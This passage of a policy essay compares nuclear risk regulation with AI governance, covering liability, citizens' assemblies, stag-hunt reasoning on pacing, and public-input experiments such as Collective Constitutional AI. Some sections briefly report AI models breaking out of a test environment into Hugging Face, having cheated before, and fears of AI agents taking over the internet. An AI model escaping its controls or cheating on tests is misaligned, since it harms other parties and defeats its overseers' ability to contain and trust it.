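A regulator that protects people without asking each of them has to decide how much risk is too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear plants at the time, explained its answer to the general public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which sorts risks into three bands. Some risks are so high that the regulator must refuse them. Others are so low that nobody need spend more on reducing them. Those in between are tolerable, meaning that people live with them for the sake of some benefit, on condition that the operator makes them "as low as reasonably practicable", taking the cost of further reductions into account. HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one.

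| Chance of death per year | What the figure marks | Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | High-risk jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | Accidents at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

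HSE derived these figures from risks that people already ran. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter.

The framework exists because of a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". In December 1987, the government told Parliament that HSE planned to publish a discussion document in the new year (Hansard, 1987). HSE published it in February 1988, invited comments, and published all of them that November. This was a change for officials, who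 had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Some of those experts said openly that most ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

A second inquiry, into plans for a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point, changed one of the numbers. Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran it, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. It rejected his proposed average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers as a regulatory standard, because a company could change the average by changing which workers it counted. Few consultations on AI leave such a clear record of how outside input changed the regulator's plans and why the regulator refused the rest. However, this input came from a barrister running a formal inquiry, and it is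 much harder to tell what the public's written comments changed.

Critics say that expert limits hide value judgements, and these limits clearly contain some. No fact of physics requires protecting the public ten times more strictly than workers. Miners may "accept" a 1 in 1,000 chance of death because they need the wages. HSE also compared the risk from radiation, which is mostly a risk of dying from cancer years after exposure, with the risk of sudden death, and admitted that this introduced some bias. But it also wrote that final judgements about tolerability are "not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who bear the risks. Publishing an expert limit is much more democratic than leaving it unstated, because anyone can read it and people can challenge it at an inquiry.

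The general limits are still in use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses the plants, restates them in a consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft's risk framework doesn't include the stricter benchmark that Barnes obtained, so it is unclear how much force that benchmark still has. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the draft sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for each site. The Delphi panel's estimates of AI catastrophe, at least 5% by 2030 for every risk, come to about 1% a year. That is about a thousand times ONR's limit for a single site, though the comparison is rough because the estimates cover a worldwide industry and include purely financial losses.

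AI regulators couldn't simply copy the table, because nobody can calculate a frontier model's chance of causing a disaster the way engineers calculate a reactor's. Engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, and combine those rates into a probability of a large release. Even then, HSE had to allow separately for human error and other factors that are hard to quantify, which it thought would raise the probability by less than a factor of ten. Most of the risk from a frontier model is of this hard-to-quantify kind. ONR's draft suggests that inspectors may concentrate on the hazard where it is high or the risk is uncertain. For AI, that would mean regulating what a model can do without waiting for agreement on how likely it is to do it.

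### Regulators who depend on the companies

A regulator can fail the public by serving the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture, or by relying on that industry for its facts. The best-known recent failure was in aviation, the usual example of expert regulation. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

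Britain's nuclear system had some protection against capture. The commission above HSE included representatives of employers, workers, local authorities and the public, but the law barred it from telling HSE what to do in any particular licensing or enforcement case. Rules like this keep industry from giving the regulator orders, but they don't give the regulator an independent source of information.

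The bigger problem in AI is getting information about risk to regulators. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises AI rules for leaving most risk assessment to the companies that build and deploy the systems. The EU's AI Act lets even the providers of general-purpose models evaluate the risks of their own models, and requires outside evaluation mainly where AI is part of a product's safety equipment or of a product that already needs such checks. The essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that company routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator is looking for. It also argues that the experts in charge are too narrow a group. Engineers who test a chatbot's individual answers can miss how very long conversations wear down its safety training. The essay notes that other scholars see self-assessment as the only realistic approach,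 because the companies have so much more expertise and money than governments.

These are good reasons to give regulators larger budgets and the right to inspect. They are weaker reasons to turn to the public instead, because a panel of citizens would depend on the developers for information even more than a regulator does. The people a system acts on, however, can report failures that the company didn't look for or would rather not mention.

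### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Liability could in theory protect exposed people without anyone consulting them or setting a limit. If a developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it has the same reason to buy a safeguard as its potential victims do. But this requires that the developer can afford to pay and that victims can prove who harmed them, which is difficult after, say, a cyberattack in which a criminal used several models.

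Suppose a firm worth $5bn could cause $100bn of harm, and a safeguard would lower the chance of this by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth 1% of $100bn, or $1bn, to society. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard is worth at most 1% of $5bn, or $50m, to its owners. If the safeguard costs $200m, the firm will refuse to buy it, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost. In general, when a safeguard cuts the probability of a harm H by p, it is worth p × H to society but only p × W to a firm whose total worth W is smaller than H. Economists call such firms "judgment-proof" because they can't pay the full damages a court could order.

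The largest developers are worth far more than $5bn, which narrows the gap between the damage and what they could pay in a medium-sized disaster, but not in the worst ones. At an illustrative $10m per life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. If the law required the firm to insure the full $100bn, and the chance of disaster was 2%, the premium would have to be at least $2bn, two-fifths of the firm's value. The safeguard would halve the expected claims and could save the firm about $1bn in premiums, so the firm would now be willing to pay $200m for it. A firm that could afford neither the premium nor the safeguard would have to stop, which supporters of insurance would consider the right outcome.

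Insurers are unlikely to offer that much cover. If the law required only $20bn, the safeguard would save $200m in expected claims and protect $50m of the firm's own value. Together, that is a quarter of what the safeguard is worth to society. Insurers would also have to price a disaster that has never happened. One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week, which might leave the insurer unable to pay too. Nuclear power has run into the same limits. US law requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a common fund. Together these cover roughly $16bn, and Congress decides what happens beyond that.

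Liability and insurance work best for frequent, moderate harms, such as wrongful refusals of credit. For harms that no firm or insurer could pay for, somebody has to be able to stop the activity before the harm occurs.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

Nobody can install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The operator must also produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is safe. California, New York and the EU ask frontier AI developers for somewhat similar documents, in the form of safety plans and risk reports. There are also technical agencies for AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But neither the US nor the EU requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. When the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the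 release of GPT-5.6, it made a request rather than issuing an order. The bills that would create a US federal regulator are still before Congress.

The closest equivalent in AI to HSE's table of limits is the set of risk thresholds that each developer sets for itself and can change. Liability rules are slightly more developed, at least in Europe, where a revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Neither the EU nor the US requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe.

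The accountable regulators that some people want to put in charge of AI safety therefore mostly don't exist yet. Until governments create them, the experts who decide will largely be the developers' own staff. A new regulator would still have to choose its limits, and Britain's regulator did this in public only after an inquiry recommended it.

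## The case for citizens chosen by lot to set the limits

A new AI regulator could take its limits from a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The members come from the public that bears the risk and, unlike survey respondents, spend days on the subject before they decide. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies on public decisions by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes them. Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for using them on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Sortition (selection by lot) and deliberation now dominate research on AI and democracy, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes, and AI companies pay for some of that research.

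### From the invitation to the official reply

Practice varies, but most assemblies go through roughly these steps:

1. A public authority sets a question, says what it will do with the answer, and hires an organiser.
2. The organiser sends invitations to thousands of randomly selected addresses. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned for 2020, sent 30,000.
3. People who are willing to take part reply with their age, sex, education and so on.
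4. The organiser draws the members from these volunteers in a stratified lot, meaning a lottery with quotas. If a fifth of adults are over 65, so are about a fifth of the members. Members usually receive a payment for their time.
5. Specialists and campaigners present evidence, and members question them.
6. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, each with a facilitator who makes sure that quiet people get to speak.
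7. The whole assembly votes on recommendations. Many assemblies adopt only those that win a large majority, such as 75%.
8. The authority replies in public, saying what it accepts and why it rejects the rest.

An assembly of citizens chosen by lot could answer questions such as how likely a disaster may be before a regulator must forbid an AI model's release. Britain's nuclear regulator answered questions of this kind with its table of tolerable risks.

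Most assemblies only advise. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes giving members "real authority to set binding goals and constraints". The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to such power because everyone else would have to obey people they didn't choose and can't remove. An exposed person who wasn't drawn would have no more control, in Pettit's sense, than she had before. An advisory assembly avoids that problem, but the authority can ignore its advice.

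### How large a panel has to be

A small panel can easily leave out a minority. If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, the probability that a purely random panel of *n* people includes no one from that group is (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member in a panel of 40 | Chance of no member in a panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 37% |
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% |
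| 10% | 1.5% | Less than 0.01% |

Having one member on the panel isn't much better than having none, since one person can't sit in five small groups at once. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a panel of 40 has about a 40% chance of including at most one of its members. For a panel of 100, the chance is about 4%.

A lottery gives everyone a similar chance of a seat, however exposed they are. That suits a risk everybody shares, such as a pandemic, much better than a harm that falls on a few. If the organiser can identify the affected group, it can solve this with a quota, such as two seats out of 40. But a quota doesn't work for people a hiring model has wrongly rejected, because nobody has a list of them and many don't know it happened.

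A panel's size also affects how much its vote reveals about the wider public. A random panel of 100 can easily be ten percentage points away from the population's view, and a panel of 40 can be fifteen points away, so a vote of 54 to 46 is weak evidence of what the public thinks. But if the public were evenly split, fewer than one in a million random panels of 100 would have 75% or more of their members vote the same way. This calculation assumes that members decide independently, which they don't after several weekends of deliberating together, but it is still a good reason to ask for a large majority.

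A bigger panel doesn't correct the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. About 1,700 people, or 6% of those invited, accepted Climate Assembly UK's invitation, and people who give up their weekends to discuss a subject probably care about it more than most. As an invented example, suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people to an assembly on AI, and half of them worry about it. If 6% of the worried people and 2% of the others accept, the pool contains 300 worried people and 100 others. Even with quotas for age and sex, about three-quarters of the panel would still be worried people, whether it had 40 members or 1,000.

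Climate Assembly UK set a quota for how concerned people were about climate change, so that volunteers' level of concern would not skew its membership. An AI assembly could ask people about AI and set a similar quota. Correcting for trust in officials or for having free weekends would be harder. Quotas also make the lottery less equal, because a volunteer from a group that rarely replies has a much better chance of a seat. In 2021, the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a method that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

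### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one. But she thinks there may not be enough time. So in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, she proposes starting with something much faster and improving on it later.

AI companies would begin by using their own chatbots to ask people what, if anything, they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI. The answers would also show where regions disagree, such as on whether to give more weight to individual privacy, as in the West, or to development, as in Africa and India.

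In the next tier, people would talk to each other online in real time, with AI facilitators, and could correct the draft and replace parts of it. The slowest tier is local and national assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. These would lead to a global assembly, preferably convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. If time ran out, there would at least be a draft.

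Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. But that correction took a very long time, and the reason for the fast tier is that time may be very short. She also describes no lottery for the online tiers, so they lack the main safeguard against hearing only from the people most eager to take part.

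The models could also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. A model with such leanings might flatten the differences among the views it summarises. It would also be hard to trace how millions of answers became one sentence of a constitution. Landemore suggests having several models argue over the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. She concedes, however, that a few labs would still control all the models.

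The labs' control seems the most serious weakness, because the companies would be running the consultation on what they may do. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning, based on projects in Singapore and the Obama administration, that online platforms can attract many participants without giving anyone influence. Landemore's slower tiers would help only if the companies accepted that an assembly could overrule their draft.

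### The race as a stag hunt

A month later, the heads of the largest AI companies began calling for a slowdown themselves. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for the industry to pace itself. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Amodei fears that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

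Amodei doesn't want to halt training. Pacing, as he uses the word, means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
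3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomes some of this but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A slowdown on terms the company helped write could protect its lead.

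In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, start from the further difficulty that the companies can't end the race even if they all mean what they say. The American labs compete inside a larger race between the United States and China, and the main argument against binding rules at home is that China would win. Each government fears that if it slows down, the other will take the lead.

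Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Many people would instead call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others. This table uses invented payoffs, with yours first in each cell and your rival's second.

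| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If you think your rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* to you on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two countries that would both prefer a shared slowdown will still race if each is only 60% sure the other will pace. Better information could lead them to cooperate without any threat of punishment.

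The argument depends on the payoff for racing alone, which is the 3 in the lower left cell. If that payoff were 5, racing would be worth more than pacing whatever the rival did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would then race even with proof that the other was pacing. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump appears to disagree. He rejected calls for a slowdown in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

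A mild slowdown is easier to agree on. Amodei says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If so, a country that slowed down while its rival raced might get a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and it would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would slow down too.

Landemore and Tang want to build that confidence through verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". The evaluators provide some verification, but the labs bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply, so they won't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

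Ordinary people with no stake in either side might well be more believable than a company's contractors, but a panel of teachers and farmers can't tell whether a distant data centre is training a larger model than its government admits. They would have to rely on professional inspectors, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to inspect nuclear sites for governments that distrust each other. The assembly could still choose the thresholds, insist on inspectors whom the labs don't pay, and publish the inspectors' findings. This would make the inspections more legitimate, but the assembly would not be monitoring the race itself.

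### A global assembly or many local ones

A panel of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. It seems unlikely that the US government would let that panel set limits for American companies, or that the Chinese members would feel free to criticise their government. So supporters of public deliberation disagree about how much to invest in a single global assembly.

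In 2024, the British group Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation set out five designs for global deliberation on AI:

- Citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly meets on AI.
- Organisers hold a series of dialogues around the world.
- An online process combines the views of many people.
- Organisers add AI questions to deliberations on other subjects.

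An independent assembly would have the most freedom to choose its subject, but no official would have to answer it. A citizens' review of a summit has a narrower subject, but its audience is already present.

The two groups are now part of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to link local assemblies to global negotiations. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) ask the people who run those negotiations to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider the results of public deliberations. They see opportunities for this at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first scheduled for July 2026, and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. They want funders to support both local assemblies and the institutions that connect them to the global talks. In September, the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run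 an assembly.

Davies and colleagues expect this to align AI policy and models with a wider range of interests, give communities more agency, and hold decision-makers accountable through public pressure and local audits. An advantage of the plan is that assemblies can start before any government agrees to a global one. But a docking point only guarantees that officials will consider a recommendation, and they can still do what they had planned. Communities that don't choose members by lot also couldn't claim that those members resemble everyone else.

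Stefaan Verhulst, who studies data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, argued before the 2025 Paris AI summit for local and regional deliberation rather than a global assembly. Their main objection is that no global public authority has the power to enforce what such an assembly decides. They also think people deliberate better about systems used in their own communities.

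The case for citizens chosen by lot is convincing for something like Avola, the benefits tool, because the Dutch city that uses it can change it, whereas no city can change how a frontier developer tests its models. California is unusual because it is home to several of these developers and already regulates them. Its legislature could enforce limits proposed by an assembly of Californians, but people in Nairobi would have no seat in that assembly.

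### Dividing the work with experts

An assembly doesn't have to make every decision about AI safety. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks and assigns only some to citizens. The breach at Hugging Face shows how this division might work.

| Task | Who does it | In a case like the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will bear | Assembly, in advance | How securely companies must isolate a dangerous model during tests |
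| Diagnose the incident | Specialists | How the models got past the controls |
| Respond to the emergency | Officials, within bounds that an assembly helped set | Whether to order the company to shut the models down |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Assembly, afterwards | Whether the company should have disclosed earlier warning signs |

In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) writes that OpenAI admitted in its report on the breach that its models had cheated before, but that this came to light only after they had harmed another company. Citizens don't need to understand the breach to judge whether OpenAI should have told people sooner.

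Xiyue's division deals with part of the objection that assemblies are too slow. France's climate convention took about nine months, while Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy between February and May 2026, so an assembly could not keep up if it tried to approve each version. It could instead set limits on what any model may be able to do before certain safeguards apply, and those limits would outlast any particular model. A permanent assembly, like the one in Paris, could revise them without starting from scratch.

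DemocracyNext considers some slowness an advantage because it gives people time to reach decisions that others accept. But Amodei expects pacing to give society more time for public deliberation, while Landemore and Tang want public deliberation to make pacing possible. This is circular, so at least one of the two, pacing or deliberation, has to begin under present conditions.

Secrecy is less of a problem for setting limits than for reviewing conduct. To decide what safeguards a model needs, members have to know that it can help someone make a pathogen, but they don't need the instructions. A review might require confidential test results or details of security flaws. Organisers could show these to a few members with security clearance, but vetting would exclude some of the people the lottery was supposed to include. Xiyue leaves the diagnosis, which is the most sensitive work, to specialists.

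Values and expertise are harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose an assembly says that a model's annual chance of causing a catastrophe must be below 1 in 100,000. Somebody still has to estimate that chance, and forecasters' estimates differ widely. Whoever makes the estimate largely decides whether the company may proceed. The assembly could recover some control by deciding what happens when experts disagree, which is a value judgment about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. For example, it could require the developer to prove that its model is safe.

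### Who picks the question and the experts

The wording of a question can settle much of the answer in advance. The French government asked its climate convention how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way, so the members worked on measures for a target they hadn't chosen. If an assembly were asked how to share the benefits of superintelligent AI, it would have trouble recommending that nobody build it. Landemore's "if anything" at least leaves people free to say that they want nothing from the technology.

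Choosing witnesses may be harder for AI than for climate change. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* notes that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for these firms, used to work for them, or own shares in them. If they all give evidence, members may hear plenty of debate about how fast to build the technology but very little from people who have lost a job or a benefit because of AI.

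Organisers can appoint an advisory board that includes opponents, let members call their own witnesses, and publish all the evidence, but somebody still has to pick the board. A stronger check is to run two assemblies at once, with separate organisers and witnesses, and compare their recommendations. If one assembly wanted a licence for every large training run and the other wanted voluntary standards, the choice of organiser would probably have mattered more than the public's views.

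### Why two rival governments would listen

Landemore expects a global AI constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than a binding treaty. No court can enforce the Declaration, but campaigners cite it and governments face consequences for flouting it. Countries that refused to take part in the constitution might lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. The threat over chips is much weaker against the United States than against countries that depend on American technology. Landemore also says the constitution would gain authority over decades, whereas Amodei is worried about the next year.

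Washington and Beijing can cooperate without an assembly when it suits them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. ABC News reports that he had earlier ranked other possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to joint testing before release and then, hardest of all, a speed limit on AI that improves itself. An assembly would add little to a ban that both governments already want. It could matter more for the speed limit, but it would be asking both governments to give up something they value, with only public opinion behind it.

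A single legislature is a more promising audience. Amodei's November essay proposes a US law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without effective human control. Congress would have to set those limits. It could ask an assembly how fast is too fast and commit in advance to a recorded vote on the answer, so that members who rejected the assembly's limit would have to do so publicly.

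## The case for AI companies asking the public directly

AI companies can find out how people want their models to behave without a new law or a citizens' assembly. Their staff already decide how a chatbot answers questions about suicide, elections or explosives, and the largest chatbots each reach about a billion people a month. The companies can also act on what they learn faster than Congress, which can take more than three months to schedule a hearing. OpenAI's Model Spec usually describes behaviour that the company expects to achieve within about three months, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

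A company can also ask people whom a national legislature would leave out. OpenAI's 2025 survey on the Model Spec, for instance, included people in Kenya. Unlike most government agencies, a company may also bind itself to the public's answer. Landemore relies on the companies for the first step of her global constitution for similar reasons.

The argument suits choices a company can reverse. If a new rule about political jokes turns out badly, the developer can withdraw it in the next update, but it can't take back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Speed also has a drawback, since a company can drop the public's rule as quickly as it adopted it.

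### Rules from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The answers were to become principles for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written rules. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many such choices determine what further training rewards, so different principles should produce a different model.

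In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected the rules from 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

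To choose among these, the researchers had software sort the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. They then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 95% of A and 75% of B agree with a statement. Overall support is about 88%, but the score is only 0.71. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74, so it ranks higher despite slightly lower overall support. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so only the second statement would have passed.

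*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone else. The multiplication makes it harder for a large group to overrule a small one, but it protects only the groups the software finds in the votes. Blind people, for example, might be spread across both groups and lose in each. The researchers also couldn't check how different ethnic groups voted, because the survey company's tools didn't let them include race.

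### Two models that differ only in their rules

The researchers could also observe the outcome without the public's input, which is usually hidden. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the training data, the number of steps and the random seed. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions.

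The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
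| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's rules did better in every category, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. This is good evidence that ordinary people's rules can reduce a recognised harm without making a model less capable.

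The public's rules made the model less prejudiced but perhaps very slightly less harmless. Huang and colleagues conclude that people found little difference between the models, but they also report that Anthropic's version scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a gap that is just statistically significant. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap of *d* points gives the higher-rated side a 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of winning. With a 22-point gap, raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time.

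The models also handled contentious questions differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But on political questions, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, which fits its rules about impartiality. These examples are suggestive, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that it was still unknown how well such models follow any particular principle.

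The researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI from the experiment, because their pilot studies had produced poor data without this filter. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large share of the public. People who have never heard of a chatbot still have an obvious stake in AI risk, because they can lose a job to one or be the victim of a scam written with its help.

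### One principle reaches Claude

The publicly trained model was an experiment, and the public exercise behind it had one documented effect on a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights and credited the exercise as the source.

This addition does well on the four questions for judging influence. The researchers recorded the input, Anthropic's earlier constitution had no specific focus on accessibility, and Anthropic adopted the principle and used it in training. It is one of the clearest cases of public input changing a commercial model, but the change was small. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new, Anthropic added one of nearly fifty new ideas.

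The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 replaced a list of short principles with a long explanation of how Claude should act and why. A small group of staff led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it. They sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models but held no public vote on the text, which Anthropic calls "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". Anthropic says it published the constitution partly so that people could offer useful feedback, but by then the text was already written.

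Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to research the experiences of nearly 81,000 Claude users, asking what they hope AI will do for them and what they fear from it. Anthropic didn't ask them to approve the constitution or choose between safeguards, and it published the results after the constitution. The interviews had about eighty times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, so Anthropic may learn much more from them about what users want. But the 2023 participants had more influence over the rules, because Anthropic's researchers had committed to training a model on what they said.

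### From a ranking to a rule

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI then formed its own "collective alignment" team to continue the work. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

A larger effort followed in August 2025, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in more detail. Instead of asking people to write rules, OpenAI asked them to judge examples:

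1. Researchers selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four responses to each.
2. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked the responses and explained their choices. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts.
3. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same responses according to the written rules.
4. Where the two rankings differed, a researcher or another AI model proposed a change to the rules.
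5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided whether to adopt the proposal.

Asking people how a chatbot should respond in specific cases can reveal disagreements that asking about principles would miss. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, but people who share those principles may still disagree about how it should answer a question about abortion. Huang and colleagues suggested showing participants examples of model behaviour for this reason.

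Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely supports the Model Spec. If the figure refers to pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Four responses make six pairs, so at 80% agreement a participant and the ranker would order slightly more than one of the six pairs differently, on average. That is a fair amount of agreement on prompts chosen to be contentious.

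But the 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading. The model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Model Spec says. An 80% average can also hide a minority who disagree on nearly everything. The gaps OpenAI found were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

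OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording, and tested whether the ranker then agreed with participants more often. In the other, a researcher drafted proposals from the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught subtleties that the automated version missed, but this approach would be hard to use with a much larger group. Neither version included a step where participants saw the proposed rule and could say whether it was what they meant.

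### Two popular requests OpenAI turned down

The internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it declined to make, as does LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows what happened next.

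| What participants supported | OpenAI's decision | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political writing aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | Allowed, whatever the topic or candidate |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Still barred |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Still barred, except in contexts such as science, news or art |

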